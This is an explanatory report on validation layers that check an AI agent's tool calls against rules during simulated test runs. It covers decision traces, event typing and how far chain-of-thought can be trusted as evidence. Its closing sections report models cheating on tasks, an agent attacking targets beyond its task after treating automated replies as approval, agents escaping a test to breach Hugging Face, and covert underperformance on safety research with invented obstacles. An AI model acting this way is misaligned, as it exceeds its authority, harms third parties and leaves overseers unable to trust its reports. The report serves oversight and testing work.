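# Checking an AI agent's decisions against rules during simulated test runs, and reporting violations

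## The agent, the simulator and the layer that checks the run

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. The tools are software functions that look up a customer, issue a refund or send an email, so a mistake can cost someone money or expose their personal data. Developers can look for such mistakes before deployment by running the agent in a simulator, software that imitates the tools, data and users the agent would meet in real use. While the agent works, a separate program called a validation layer records its actions, compares the record with explicit rules (often called guardrails) and reports any violations.

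### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the conversation so far, then either writes a message to the user or asks for a tool call, giving the tool's name and arguments. The tool runs, the model reads the result, and the loop starts again. It ends when the agent finishes the task or the run hits a limit. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on a simulated smartphone built at Meta, allows one tool call per step and stops the run after at most 200 steps.

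A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the agent harness, turns that text into tool calls and passes the results back to the model. Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests the model and the harness together. The same model can also behave differently when it has different tools to choose from, as Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) note in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a set of 555 simulated business tasks from the software company Salesforce.

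*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into reads, writes and messages. A read fetches information and can breach someone's privacy. A write changes a stored record, so it can break a policy and may be hard to undo. A message doesn't change the database, but it can give the user false information.

### What the simulator supplies

The simulator has to give the agent working tools and a world for them to act on, which in practice is a set of databases filled with made-up records. When the agent cancels an order, the simulated order changes to "cancelled", and the next lookup shows the change. The simulator resets everything after the run. The smartphone in *Gaia2* has twelve apps with 101 tools in total, and Froger and colleagues label each tool as read-only or write. They also generate data that is consistent across apps, so the same contacts appear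 in messages and email.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a simulator for business workflows. The paper describes a review of each test case before use, which checks whether the records in different systems match and whether an agent can reach the intended result with the tools it has. Each case also comes with a written operating policy and a fixed date and time, so a rule about a deadline gives the same answer whenever someone repeats the test. The simulated tools do not enforce the whole policy, so an agent may be able to make a call that the policy forbids, just as a human employee may have the system permissions to do something the handbook rules out. A validation layer can detect such calls.

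A second language model usually plays the user. In *CRM-Agent-Bench*, this model receives a goal and, like a real customer, has access only to the agent's replies, not to the tool calls, the database or the agent's private reasoning. It writes each new message in response to the last reply, so the conversation is unscripted and can differ between runs.

Some simulators also run a clock. In *Gaia2* the clock keeps running while the model generates a response, so a new email may arrive before a slow agent acts. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) uses scheduled events, such as a colleague's reply, to fit hours of simulated time into minutes of real time.

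A scenario is one situation set up in this way, with its starting records, the user's goal and any scheduled events. A run is one pass through a scenario. A single run is weak evidence because models vary from one attempt to the next. Banerjee and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash repeatedly on 555 tasks. It passed 480 in both the second and third rounds, but 30 tasks switched between pass and fail between those rounds.

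### A running example

The following run is invented. An online shop is testing a customer-support agent, and the simulator produces seven events:

- **e1:** A customer asks for a refund and gives an email address.
- **e2:** The agent looks up the customer.
- **e3:** The tool returns the customer's name, email, address and date of birth.
- **e4:** The agent refunds the order without reading its date.
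- **e5:** The tool confirms the refund.
- **e6:** The agent sends the customer a marketing email.
- **e7:** The agent tells the customer that the refund is done.

The shop has three rules:

- **R1:** The agent may refund only orders under 30 days old, and only after reading the order's date.
- **R2:** The agent may not send a marketing email without recorded consent.
- **R3:** The agent must tell the customer about the refund before the run ends.

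The checker has to do something different for each rule. R1 combines a fact about the order with a requirement about the sequence of the agent's actions, so the checker has to look back at what the agent read before it paid. For R2, the checker needs to know what the shop's records contain about consent. R3 sets a deadline, and the checker may have to wait until then.

Real test designs contain similar rules. Anthropic sketches a refund test in which the agent must verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100 and send a confirmation. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) uses as its motivating case a support assistant that must respect privacy rules and lists of people who have opted out of messages.

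### Where the validation layer sits and what it does

The layer fits naturally between the agent and its tools. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a simulated medical evacuation planning agent with the layer in this position. The researchers chose it because even if an attacker misleads the agent, its calls still have to pass through this point, so the record does not depend on the agent's own account of what it did. Here the layer can also hold back a call before it takes effect, which it could not do if it only received copies of the calls.

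All of this assumes that every relevant call passes through the layer. The same team found three tools in their own system that could put a record in a forbidden location without triggering the check meant to prevent it, even though the rule itself was correct.

The layer's work has four steps.

**Record.** The layer stores messages, tool calls, results and state changes in order, as a decision trace. In the example, the trace runs from e1 to e7. The layer should take each fact from the system that holds it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's statement that someone approved an action is not evidence of approval. By the same reasoning, the tool's confirmation (e5) is better evidence of a refund than the agent's statement that it made one (e7).

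**Event typing** turns each log entry into one of a fixed set of kinds, such as "refund" or "marketing message", that a rule can refer to. Rules are hard to write for raw logs because two shops may give their refund functions different names. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four calls: a database search, a read, a request to confirm a deletion, and the deletion. The rule requires an approval before any destructive action. Typing drops the search and the read, which are irrelevant to this rule, and leaves an approval followed by a destructive action, so the rule is satisfied. In another of the paper's traces, the agent exports data with no approval anywhere in the log, which violates the matching rule for exports.

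Mistakes at this step affect every later step. The same study assigned event types by keywords in tool names, and the keyword "ack", meant to identify approvals, also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. Some harmless lookups were labelled as approvals or payments. After the team fixed these errors, the share of successful attacks that the rules caught on one benchmark rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, with no change to the rules.

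**Evaluate the rules.** A monitor is a program that reads the typed events one at a time and records what it needs to check its rule. For R1, it could list the orders whose dates the agent has read and consult that list at each refund. Other rules depend on the meaning of a text, such as whether a message tells the customer about the refund. Developers often use a second language model, known as an LLM judge, to check these. AgentPex, the tool presented in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026), also uses a language model to extract the rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions. Checking can happen during the run or afterwards, and the platform behind *Gaia2* supports both.

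**Report.** The layer then reports which rule the agent broke and which events show it. Paduraru and colleagues propose a framework that would find the first step that violates a rule and save enough information to replay the run, so that a developer can reproduce the fault and test a fix. They have so far published the design but no experimental results.

### The origin in runtime verification

Runtime verification means checking a running program against a formal specification, and computer scientists were doing it long before language models could call tools. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2009) compares it with testing and with model checking, a technique that explores every state a model of the program can reach. Exhaustive exploration is hardly feasible for an agent whose next step comes from a large language model. Runtime verification needs only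 a record of what the program did and a precise statement of what it should have done, but its result applies only to the observed execution.

In lecture slides on runtime verification, Leucker (2023) says it is similar to a form of testing in which the tester sends inputs to a system and a monitor reports violations. When an agent is tested in simulation, the scenarios are the inputs and the validation layer is the monitor. In *Runtime Monitoring*, Nickovic, Brockmeyer and Teige (2019) describe this arrangement as a standard engineering pattern for systems in a test environment. They warn that monitoring does not ensure that the tests cover enough situations, which is equally true for agents. If no scenario includes a customer who has refused marketing, the monitor for R2 never checks that case.

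In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which function follows which, but an agent's model picks both the action and its arguments as it goes. Rules about sequence therefore matter more for agents, because harm often comes from a series of calls that each look ordinary. For example, a bank transfer may be dangerous only because the account number came from a stranger's email. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues worry about similar cases. They applied their rules to runs that other researchers had already recorded, which shows that a monitor can work without a simulator. A simulator adds a live agent, which can react when a tool fails or a user objects.

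*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, rates runtime monitoring as the most mature of the formal methods tried on language-model agents and the only one with demonstrated use in production. However, the guarantees from monitoring extend only one or a few steps ahead.

### Why the final result is not enough

Many tests of agents check only how the run ended. For example, τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and retail customer-service tasks, compares the final state of the database with the expected one and gives a pass or a fail, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). This is much better than relying on the agent's own account, because an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

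But the final state shows little about how the agent got there. In the invented example, the database shows a refund whether or not the agent checked the order's date. A near-miss is when an agent skips a required check but reaches a permitted result by luck.

Several teams have measured how many rule violations benchmark scores miss. Sharma and colleagues took 58 runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, that had perfect scores on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 48 of them (83%), the agent had broken at least one procedural rule. This figure makes the problem sound worse than it is, because 449 of the 723 violations across all the Claude runs in the study were cases of writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. The instructions prohibited this, but it need not harm anyone.

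Cao and colleagues focused on more serious faults, such as breaking the shop's or airline's policy, misstating it to the customer, or inventing data. They tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench and found that 27% to 78% of the runs scored as successes, depending on the model and the domain, contained at least one violation. GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 79% to 58% when they stopped counting those runs as successes. An LLM judge identified the violations, but the researchers also checked all 131 flagged airline successes by hand and agreed with the judge on about 94% or more of them.

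Newer models still show a gap, though this comparison starts from a weaker form of grading. On *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a grader that reads only the agent's replies overstates success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined in this way. In one run, the agent charged a customer $15.50 twice, but its reply was fine and the checks on its actions and their order passed. The customer's loyalty balance revealed the error, because it was 310 points instead of 155. The final state can therefore expose a fault that a check of the steps misses, so it helps if a validation layer checks both.

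An agent can also follow every prohibition and still fail the task. The same benchmark has 165 tasks that forbid particular actions or changes. Across sixteen systems, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% of attempts at these tasks but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. An agent that does nothing would comply with a ban on unwanted marketing emails, which is one reason to have rules like R3 that require it to act.

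## What the decision trace records

A rule can refer only to what the validation layer has recorded. If the trace leaves out an order's date or a customer's consent, a monitor cannot determine whether a refund or a marketing email broke the rules. Developers therefore have to decide what the trace records before they write the rules, or at least alongside them.

### The parts of an event

In their tests of the medical evacuation agent, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues give every event in the decision trace six parts:

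e = ⟨τ, α, κ, ι, ā, λ⟩

Here τ is the time, α the actor, κ the kind of event, ι the tool, ā the arguments, and λ a set of labels for the content, such as "personal data". The paper lists four kinds of event: a tool call, a tool result, an observation and a user message. With made-up times, tool names and order details, the shop's run looks like this:

| Event | Time | Actor | Kind | Tool | Arguments or returned values | Labels |
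|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 10:00:00 | customer | user message | none | refund request for order 1182, email address | personal data |
| e2 | 10:00:05 | agent | tool call | find_customer | email address | lookup |
| e3 | 10:00:06 | shop system | tool result | find_customer | name, email, address, date of birth | personal data |
| e4 | 10:00:12 | agent | tool call | issue_refund | order 1182, $40 | refund |
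| e5 | 10:00:13 | shop system | tool result | issue_refund | order 1182 refunded | refund |
| e6 | 10:00:20 | agent | tool call | send_email | customer's email, spring sale text | marketing |
| e7 | 10:00:31 | agent | agent message | none | confirmation of the refund | refund notice |

The last row doesn't fit the paper's scheme, which has no kind for a message from the agent to the user. R3 depends on such a message, so the shop has to add a fifth kind, as the table does, or make the agent send its replies through a tool.

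With events in this form, a monitor for R1 can search the tool results before e4 for the date of order 1182. None of them contains it. R2 requires consent, but the agent never looked it up, so no event contains information about it.

Some values will always be missing, so the layer needs a fixed way to treat them. In the evacuation study, if a record has no location, a condition on its location counts as false and doesn't cause an error. If the shop adopted the same convention for dates, the wording of its rules would affect which refunds are flagged. With no date in the trace, "the order is under 30 days old" and "the order is over 30 days old" are both false. A rule that permits refunds only for orders under 30 days old would flag e4, while a rule that forbids refunds for orders over 30 days old would not.

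The actor, meaning whoever took the recorded action, is easy to overlook. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues included it in their event model from the start but didn't use it until late in the project. They now accept an approval only when the recorded actor is someone other than the agent, because a rule that requires approval means little if the agent can give the approval itself.

Three monitors cover where data and aircraft may go, the order and timing of actions, and the meaning of text. All three read the same stream of events, so their verdicts concern the same event and the layer can combine them into one decision.

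### One call, one timestamp

A single tool call often changes several things. The refund may mark order 1182 as refunded, return $40 to the customer's card and take loyalty points off the account. These changes happen together, and Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues require the trace to give them the same timestamp.

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the agent must read an order's date no more than three steps before refunding the order. The agent reads the order, then the customer's record, then issues the refund. The date is two steps old, so the run complies. Now suppose the order lookup returns the date, price, status and delivery address, and the logger counts each as a separate step. The date is step 1, the delivery address is step 4, and the customer's record is step 5 at the earliest, so the refund is step 6 or later. The date is now at least five steps old, and the monitor wrongly reports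 a violation.

Separate timestamps also make the trace record states that never existed. If a rule requires every refunded order to have a matching payment, a monitor that runs after the order's status has changed but before the payment appears will report a false violation. Neither problem causes a crash, so the fault is hard to notice. The amount of distortion depends on how many facts each tool returns.

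In their study of runs recorded by other researchers, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues discard events that no rule mentions when a rule checks only whether an approval came at any earlier point, because this leaves the order of the remaining events unchanged. For rules with a time limit, they keep the clock times. They show the difference with short logs they wrote themselves. Under a rule that consent expires after 24 hours, the same data export passes when the consent is 12 hours old and fails when it is 48 hours old.

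The trace should take its timestamps from the simulator's clock. When simulated time runs faster than real time, timestamps from the computer's own clock would make consent given two simulated days earlier look recent.

### Where to record

The three practical places to collect events are the simulator's state, the connection between the agent and its tools, and the logging built into the agent's framework.

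The simulator's state is all in its databases, so the layer can copy them before and after each call and list the differences. This catches every change, including those that a tool's reply leaves out, such as the change in loyalty balance that exposed the double charge in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. But lookups such as e2 and e3 don't change a database, so they wouldn't appear in the differences. Neither would a reply to the customer or a call that a tool refused. The differences also don't show who made a change, so a refund by the agent and a scheduled refund by the simulator can look identical.

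An interceptor between the agent and its tools records each call and its arguments in order, including lookups and refused calls. It misses anything that reaches the databases by another route and any side effect that the tool doesn't report. It also misses the conversation with the user unless the developer sends it those messages. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues record calls at this point, and their guarantee excludes such unseen actions and changes, as well as approvals when the recorder can't identify who gave them.

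They reduce the problem in two ways. Alongside the events, they maintain a model of the simulated world that the monitors consult, containing the location of every record and a log of permissions. They also wrote a coverage test after finding the three tools that escaped their check. For each tool that can store a record, the test tries to put one in a forbidden place and passes only if the layer refuses. All five such tools now pass.

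Framework logging is the easiest to set up, since it needs no changes to the tools. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) uses it to learn an agent's normal behaviour during a trial phase and derive access rules from that behaviour. It records the prompt, intermediate reasoning and output of each call to the language model. These records usually include the inputs to tools, and the tools' results appear in the prompt of the next model call.

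A log of the model's inputs and outputs includes a tool's result only once the model reads it. If a run ends right after a tool call, the result may be missing when the validation layer checks the log. A tool request in the model's output also doesn't prove that the tool ran.

### What two common frameworks record

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), already produces typed events. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, a tool event contains the function, its arguments, its result, any error and the completion time. An approval event contains the call under review, the approver's name, an optional explanation and one of five decisions: approve, modify, reject, escalate or terminate. Other events record the starting state of a test case and later changes to it. These events are close to what a validation layer needs, if the developer keeps the simulated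 records where Inspect tracks changes.

Inspect also shortens some of its records, keeping at most 100 lines of input or output text for commands and files in the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent can run code. A monitor that relies on this log can't check rules about text beyond that limit. Developers could attach a validation layer through either of two modules listed in UK AISI's *Reference*, one for approval policies and another for hooks that run at set moments in an evaluation.

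OpenTelemetry is a more general, open standard for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation, and its conventions for naming the parts of a span let different programs read each other's logs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span called "execute_tool" for a tool call, with fields for the tool's name, an identifier for the call and the type of any error. Arguments and results are optional, and the default is to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs because they are often large and sensitive. With these settings, the shop's log would show that the agent called issue_refund but not for which order.

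The same text recommends recording the full content where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it, such as in pre-production environments. A simulator with invented customers clearly qualifies. So developers can use these conventions for a decision trace, but only if they change the defaults.

The conventions are also still changing. Their official page, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, is now a notice that directs readers to a separate repository. The move came in June 2026, with the release of version 1.42.0 of the wider conventions, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that in August the conventions for generative AI still had "Development" status and no official release. A team that builds monitors on these field names should record which version it used and expect to update the monitors.

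Any log can have gaps. UK AISI recently fixed a fault in Inspect that left some agent commands unrecorded, and Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues found several faults in their own test program that could invalidate a run without producing an error. OpenTelemetry (2026) notes in a blog post that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Under a rule like R2, an agent whose marketing email went unrecorded would appear to have complied.

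The best reason to record in more than one place is that the records can be checked against each other. If the database shows a refund but the interceptor recorded no matching call, the developer knows the trace is incomplete before trusting any verdict based on it. If the interceptor recorded a call that the model never requested, the fault is probably in the program around the model.

### Turning tool names into event types

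In the shop's trace, the name issue_refund makes the event's type obvious. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues had to assign types to tools that other people had written and named, and they did so by matching keywords in the names. For example, a tool counts as destructive if its name contains "delete" or "cancel", and as financial if it contains "transfer" or "payment". They use five types for risky actions and one for approvals.

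To measure the accuracy of this method, 54 tool names were labelled by hand, without looking at how the labels would affect the results. The keywords assigned 30 risky types, of which 27 were correct, a precision of 0.90. They should have assigned 32, so their recall was 0.84. They found all seven destructive tools but wrongly marked two others as destructive, and they missed two of the six tools that send data out.

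One bad keyword can do more damage than an average suggests. The faulty keyword "ack" made 595 calls to Slack tools count as approvals. Once a call counted as an approval, the monitor stopped flagging risky actions for the rest of that run. On the Slack tasks alone, fixing the approval keywords raised the share of successful attacks that the rules caught from 40.3% to 63.9%.

The researchers then repeated their analysis with three other ways of assigning types to the tools. They used two datasets, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests whether instructions hidden in an agent's data can divert it from its task. STAC consists of 483 recorded attacks in which a series of harmless-looking tool calls leads to a harmful one.

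| Typing | AgentDojo attacks flagged | AgentDojo harmless runs flagged | STAC attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 70.1% | 29.3% | 71.8% |
| Corrected by hand | 79.9% | 43.9% | 73.1% |
| Ambiguous tools left out | 69.0% | 26.0% | 61.7% |

The remaining variant, which added the missing types to the keyword types, gave the same results as the hand-corrected one.

The correct labels made the rules less selective. The share of attacks flagged rose by about 10 percentage points, while the share of harmless runs flagged rose by almost 15. These recordings contain hardly any approvals, so a rule that requires approval before a risky action flags nearly every action of a risky type. The correct labels identify more of these actions in both attacks and ordinary work. Accurate event types are necessary, but they can't make up for information missing from the trace.

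In STAC, 136 of the 483 attacks end in an action that none of the five types covers, such as a change to a spam filter or a calendar entry. The monitor receives no event for these actions, so it can't flag them.

Events can also have the right type and still fail to match. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues had two operations that required the same permission to share a record. One looked up the permission by the partner organisation's name, and the other by the group of systems the destination belonged to. In their hand-written attacks nobody had granted permission, so both lookups correctly found nothing. They discovered the fault only when they generated random variations of their scenarios and the layer refused all 33 legitimate requests. The equivalent in the shop would be a lookup that records "order 1182" and a refund that records "the customer's latest order". A monitor for R1 couldn't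 match the two, even though they refer to the same order.

A team with its own simulator can avoid much of this because it writes the tools and can declare each one's type by hand, as in *Gaia2*. The work seems manageable. When Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues moved their system from medical evacuation to military supply convoys, they needed about forty lines of new content, including a list that maps the new tool names to the existing types. A declared type isn't always enough, though, because a tool like the shop's send_email can send a receipt or an advertisement, and only the text of the message shows which.

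### What existing recordings leave out

Published recordings lack several kinds of information, including approvals. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues checked AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge. R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of runs or records that contain each kind of information.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
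| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| Structured state | none | none | none |
| Whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

None of the 6,899 runs in AgentDojo contains an explicit approval. The three datasets were designed to measure whether attacks succeed, which doesn't require approvals or timestamps. As a result, a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" can't be checked in any of them.

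The search for approvals looked at tool names, so it could have missed some. Users usually give permission in ordinary language, so the team also searched their messages. This can't help in AgentDojo, where each run's only user message sets the task at the start, before the agent has proposed anything. In STAC, where users write an average of 2.6 messages per run, a loose search found wording that sounds like approval in 70 of the 483 runs, up from 6, and a stricter search found it in 39. The approval came early enough to affect the harmful step in only 3 runs.

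For comparison, the team ran the same search on 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, the airline and retail test. Users there write about seven messages per run, and the agent's instructions require it to get the user's confirmation before it changes a record. τ-bench has no approval tool either, but in 52.5% of the runs the user clearly gives permission before the change, always in reply to an agent message with no tool call. The rate was far above STAC's 0.6% for both of these older models, GPT-4o (58.0% on airline tasks and 65.4% on retail) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (46.5% and 47.4%).

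Agents changed a record in 88.7% of the τ-bench runs, so roughly 59% of the runs with a change contain an approval in the right place. In the rest, either the agent skipped the confirmation or the search missed the customer's wording. The recordings alone don't show which happened, and a monitor that relied on the same search would report both as violations. Logging approval as an explicit event would distinguish the two cases.

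The comparison also shows that what a trace can record depends partly on the scenario's design. An approval field in the trace will stay empty if the simulated user has no turn in which to approve anything.

### Twelve fields and what they contribute

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues use this audit to derive a minimal list of twelve fields for each event. The examples below show these fields for the shop's refund.

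| Field | Example for the refund |
|---|---|
| timestamp | 10:00:12, simulated time |
| actor | the support agent |
| tool | issue_refund |
| action | financial |
| object | order 1182 |
| recipient | the customer who placed the order |
| source | the customer's request, e1 |
| approval_id | empty, because nobody approved it |
| session_id | the identifier of this run |
| state_before | order paid |
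| state_after | order refunded |
| trust_domain | the shop's own systems |

Compared with the six-part event, this list splits the arguments into the object, the recipient and the source, and adds the approval, the session, the trust domain and the state before and after the action. The six-part event can hold most of this information, but it leaves the details to whoever defines the arguments and labels. With twelve named fields, other people can see at once what a dataset lacks. The published datasets include the tool, the action, and some of the objects and recipients, but no real timestamps, approval identifiers, session identifiers, states or trust domains.

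Recording the extra fields should be easy, because the program that runs the agent already has them when it calls a tool. The existing frameworks cover part of the list. Inspect records times, approvals and changes of state. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes identifiers for the agent, the conversation and the data source, which roughly match the actor, the session and the source. The OpenTelemetry fields for a tool call don't include an approval or the state before and after the call, so a developer would have to add those.

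Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues also tried to measure how useful each group of fields is. For the banking runs from AgentDojo, they hid most of the trace from the monitor and then restored it in stages.

When the monitor could see only the type of each action, its payment rule flagged 79.2% of the successful attacks and 44.0% of the harmless runs. This high false alarm rate is unsurprising, since payments are a normal part of banking. In the next stage, the monitor could also see the payee's identity, and the rule flagged a transfer only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account data. The rule then flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs.

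The improvement is a drop from 11 flagged runs to 6, out of only 25 harmless runs. A larger comparison supports it, with the payee check removing 75 flags across 700 harmless banking runs by all the models in AgentDojo. The check could not have added any flags, because it only narrows the original rule.

The third stage added a check on the source of the information about earlier payees. The check changed neither figure on the original recordings, but fields that describe the past can be trusted only if they come from an authenticated source.

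The last two stages, which would have added approvals and then timestamps and states, produced no result because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained an approval or a timestamp. The argument for these fields is plausible, and the hand-written logs show that rules can use them, but these datasets can't show how much the fields would improve detection. τ-bench has the approvals but no attacks to detect. The researchers suggest that the most useful new dataset would combine τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's labelled attacks.

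## Whether the agent's written reasoning counts as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This text can form part of the decision trace. Suppose the shop's agent had written "this order is 12 days old, so I can refund it" just before the refund at e4. No tool result contained the order's date. A validation layer that accepted the sentence as evidence would report that the agent had followed R1, while one that searched the tool results for the date would report a violation.

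### Three meanings of "decision process"

The phrase "decision process" can mean the computation inside the model, the reasoning the model writes, or the sequence of checks and actions the agent carries out. A validation layer can read the checks and actions if the recording is complete, and the written reasoning if the model's provider makes it available, but not the computation. Researchers can measure some internal activity in models with public weights, but these measurements don't give them a readable list of reasons.

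Evidence about one of these doesn't automatically carry over to another. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, ran two case studies on three open models. In the first, the models reasoned about security vulnerabilities. Measurements of the models' internals gave evidence that the models represented the relevant information and that it influenced their output. Yet a checker that read the reasoning did no better than always guessing the most common verdict, even though it was given the correct answer for comparison. In the second, the models saw a hint attributed to an authority. The checker could tell which answers had changed, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

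*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that users of hosted models only sometimes receive the reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) suggests that a company could have a separate model summarise or clean up the reasoning before users see it. In a forum thread, *Massive Regression*, users of Google's AI Studio have complained that the detailed reasoning disappeared.

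Even official testers can face limits. OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

A developer should therefore check the provider's current documentation before writing a rule that depends on the agent's reasoning. The trace should also record whether the reasoning text is the original or a summary, because a summary is written by a second model and may omit the sentence that would have revealed a violation.

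### What the reasoning can add

The strongest argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that it can reveal a plan before the agent acts. OpenAI found that when its models were about to cheat on a task, they often wrote this openly in their reasoning, sometimes with the words "Let's hack". A second language model could read this text and flag the cheating. Without the reasoning, someone checking a coding agent might have to search thousands of lines of finished code for the cheat.

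Reasoning can also explain a call that looks odd or one that looks fine. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated security exercises, where it sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task. The agent often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Without the reasoning, a log of messages and calls would show a request followed by a reply, but not that the agent had grounds to doubt that anyone had approved the attack.

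Investigators also find written reasoning useful after an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, led an outside analysis of the breach. He wrote that the work would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

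### How often models leave out what influenced them

Reasoning is called faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as information passing from the prompt to the written reasoning, and from there to the answer. If the prompt changes the answer directly, the reasoning may look plausible without representing what produced the answer. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Even if it does, the reasoning can contain errors. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a study of school mathematics, points out that a model may need its written steps to reach the answer even when those steps are wrong.

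In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In April 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with twelve open models, 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the average was 53.9%. This kind of hint matters for a support agent because customers will often tell it what they think the right decision is.

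These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can also shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. A low score on the hint test therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning is made up, but an influence that isn't mentioned in the text is still hard for a validation layer to detect.

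When the agent's reasoning isn't available, its final message is a poor substitute. Young searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, because a mention of the hint isn't always an admission of following it, but the difference is large. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), examines this gap further.

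### What is known about agents

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from working as an agent that makes dozens of tool calls. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports no findings on long agent tasks because the models its researchers could train were too weak to complete them reliably.

OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist when it worked on AI safety research. In most of these sessions, the agent's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The researchers then gave the agent matched coding tasks, some described as safety research and others as work on AI capabilities. It completed about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the tasks described as safety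 research and about 16% on the others, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Comparing results let the researchers measure the difference without relying on the agent's explanation. The cause is still unclear, though one researcher suggests that the model found the tasks suspicious but didn't want to refuse openly.

Newer models can also control what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI told its models to change their reasoning in particular ways. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), GPT-5.5 Thinking complied only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while GPT-6 Astra managed 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, with no written reasoning. In those runs, a monitor on the tool calls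 would have worked as usual, but a layer that relied on reasoning would have had nothing to read.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitoring comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to try, so the results are weaker evidence that it would do so without being told. The overview also reports that GPT-6 Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

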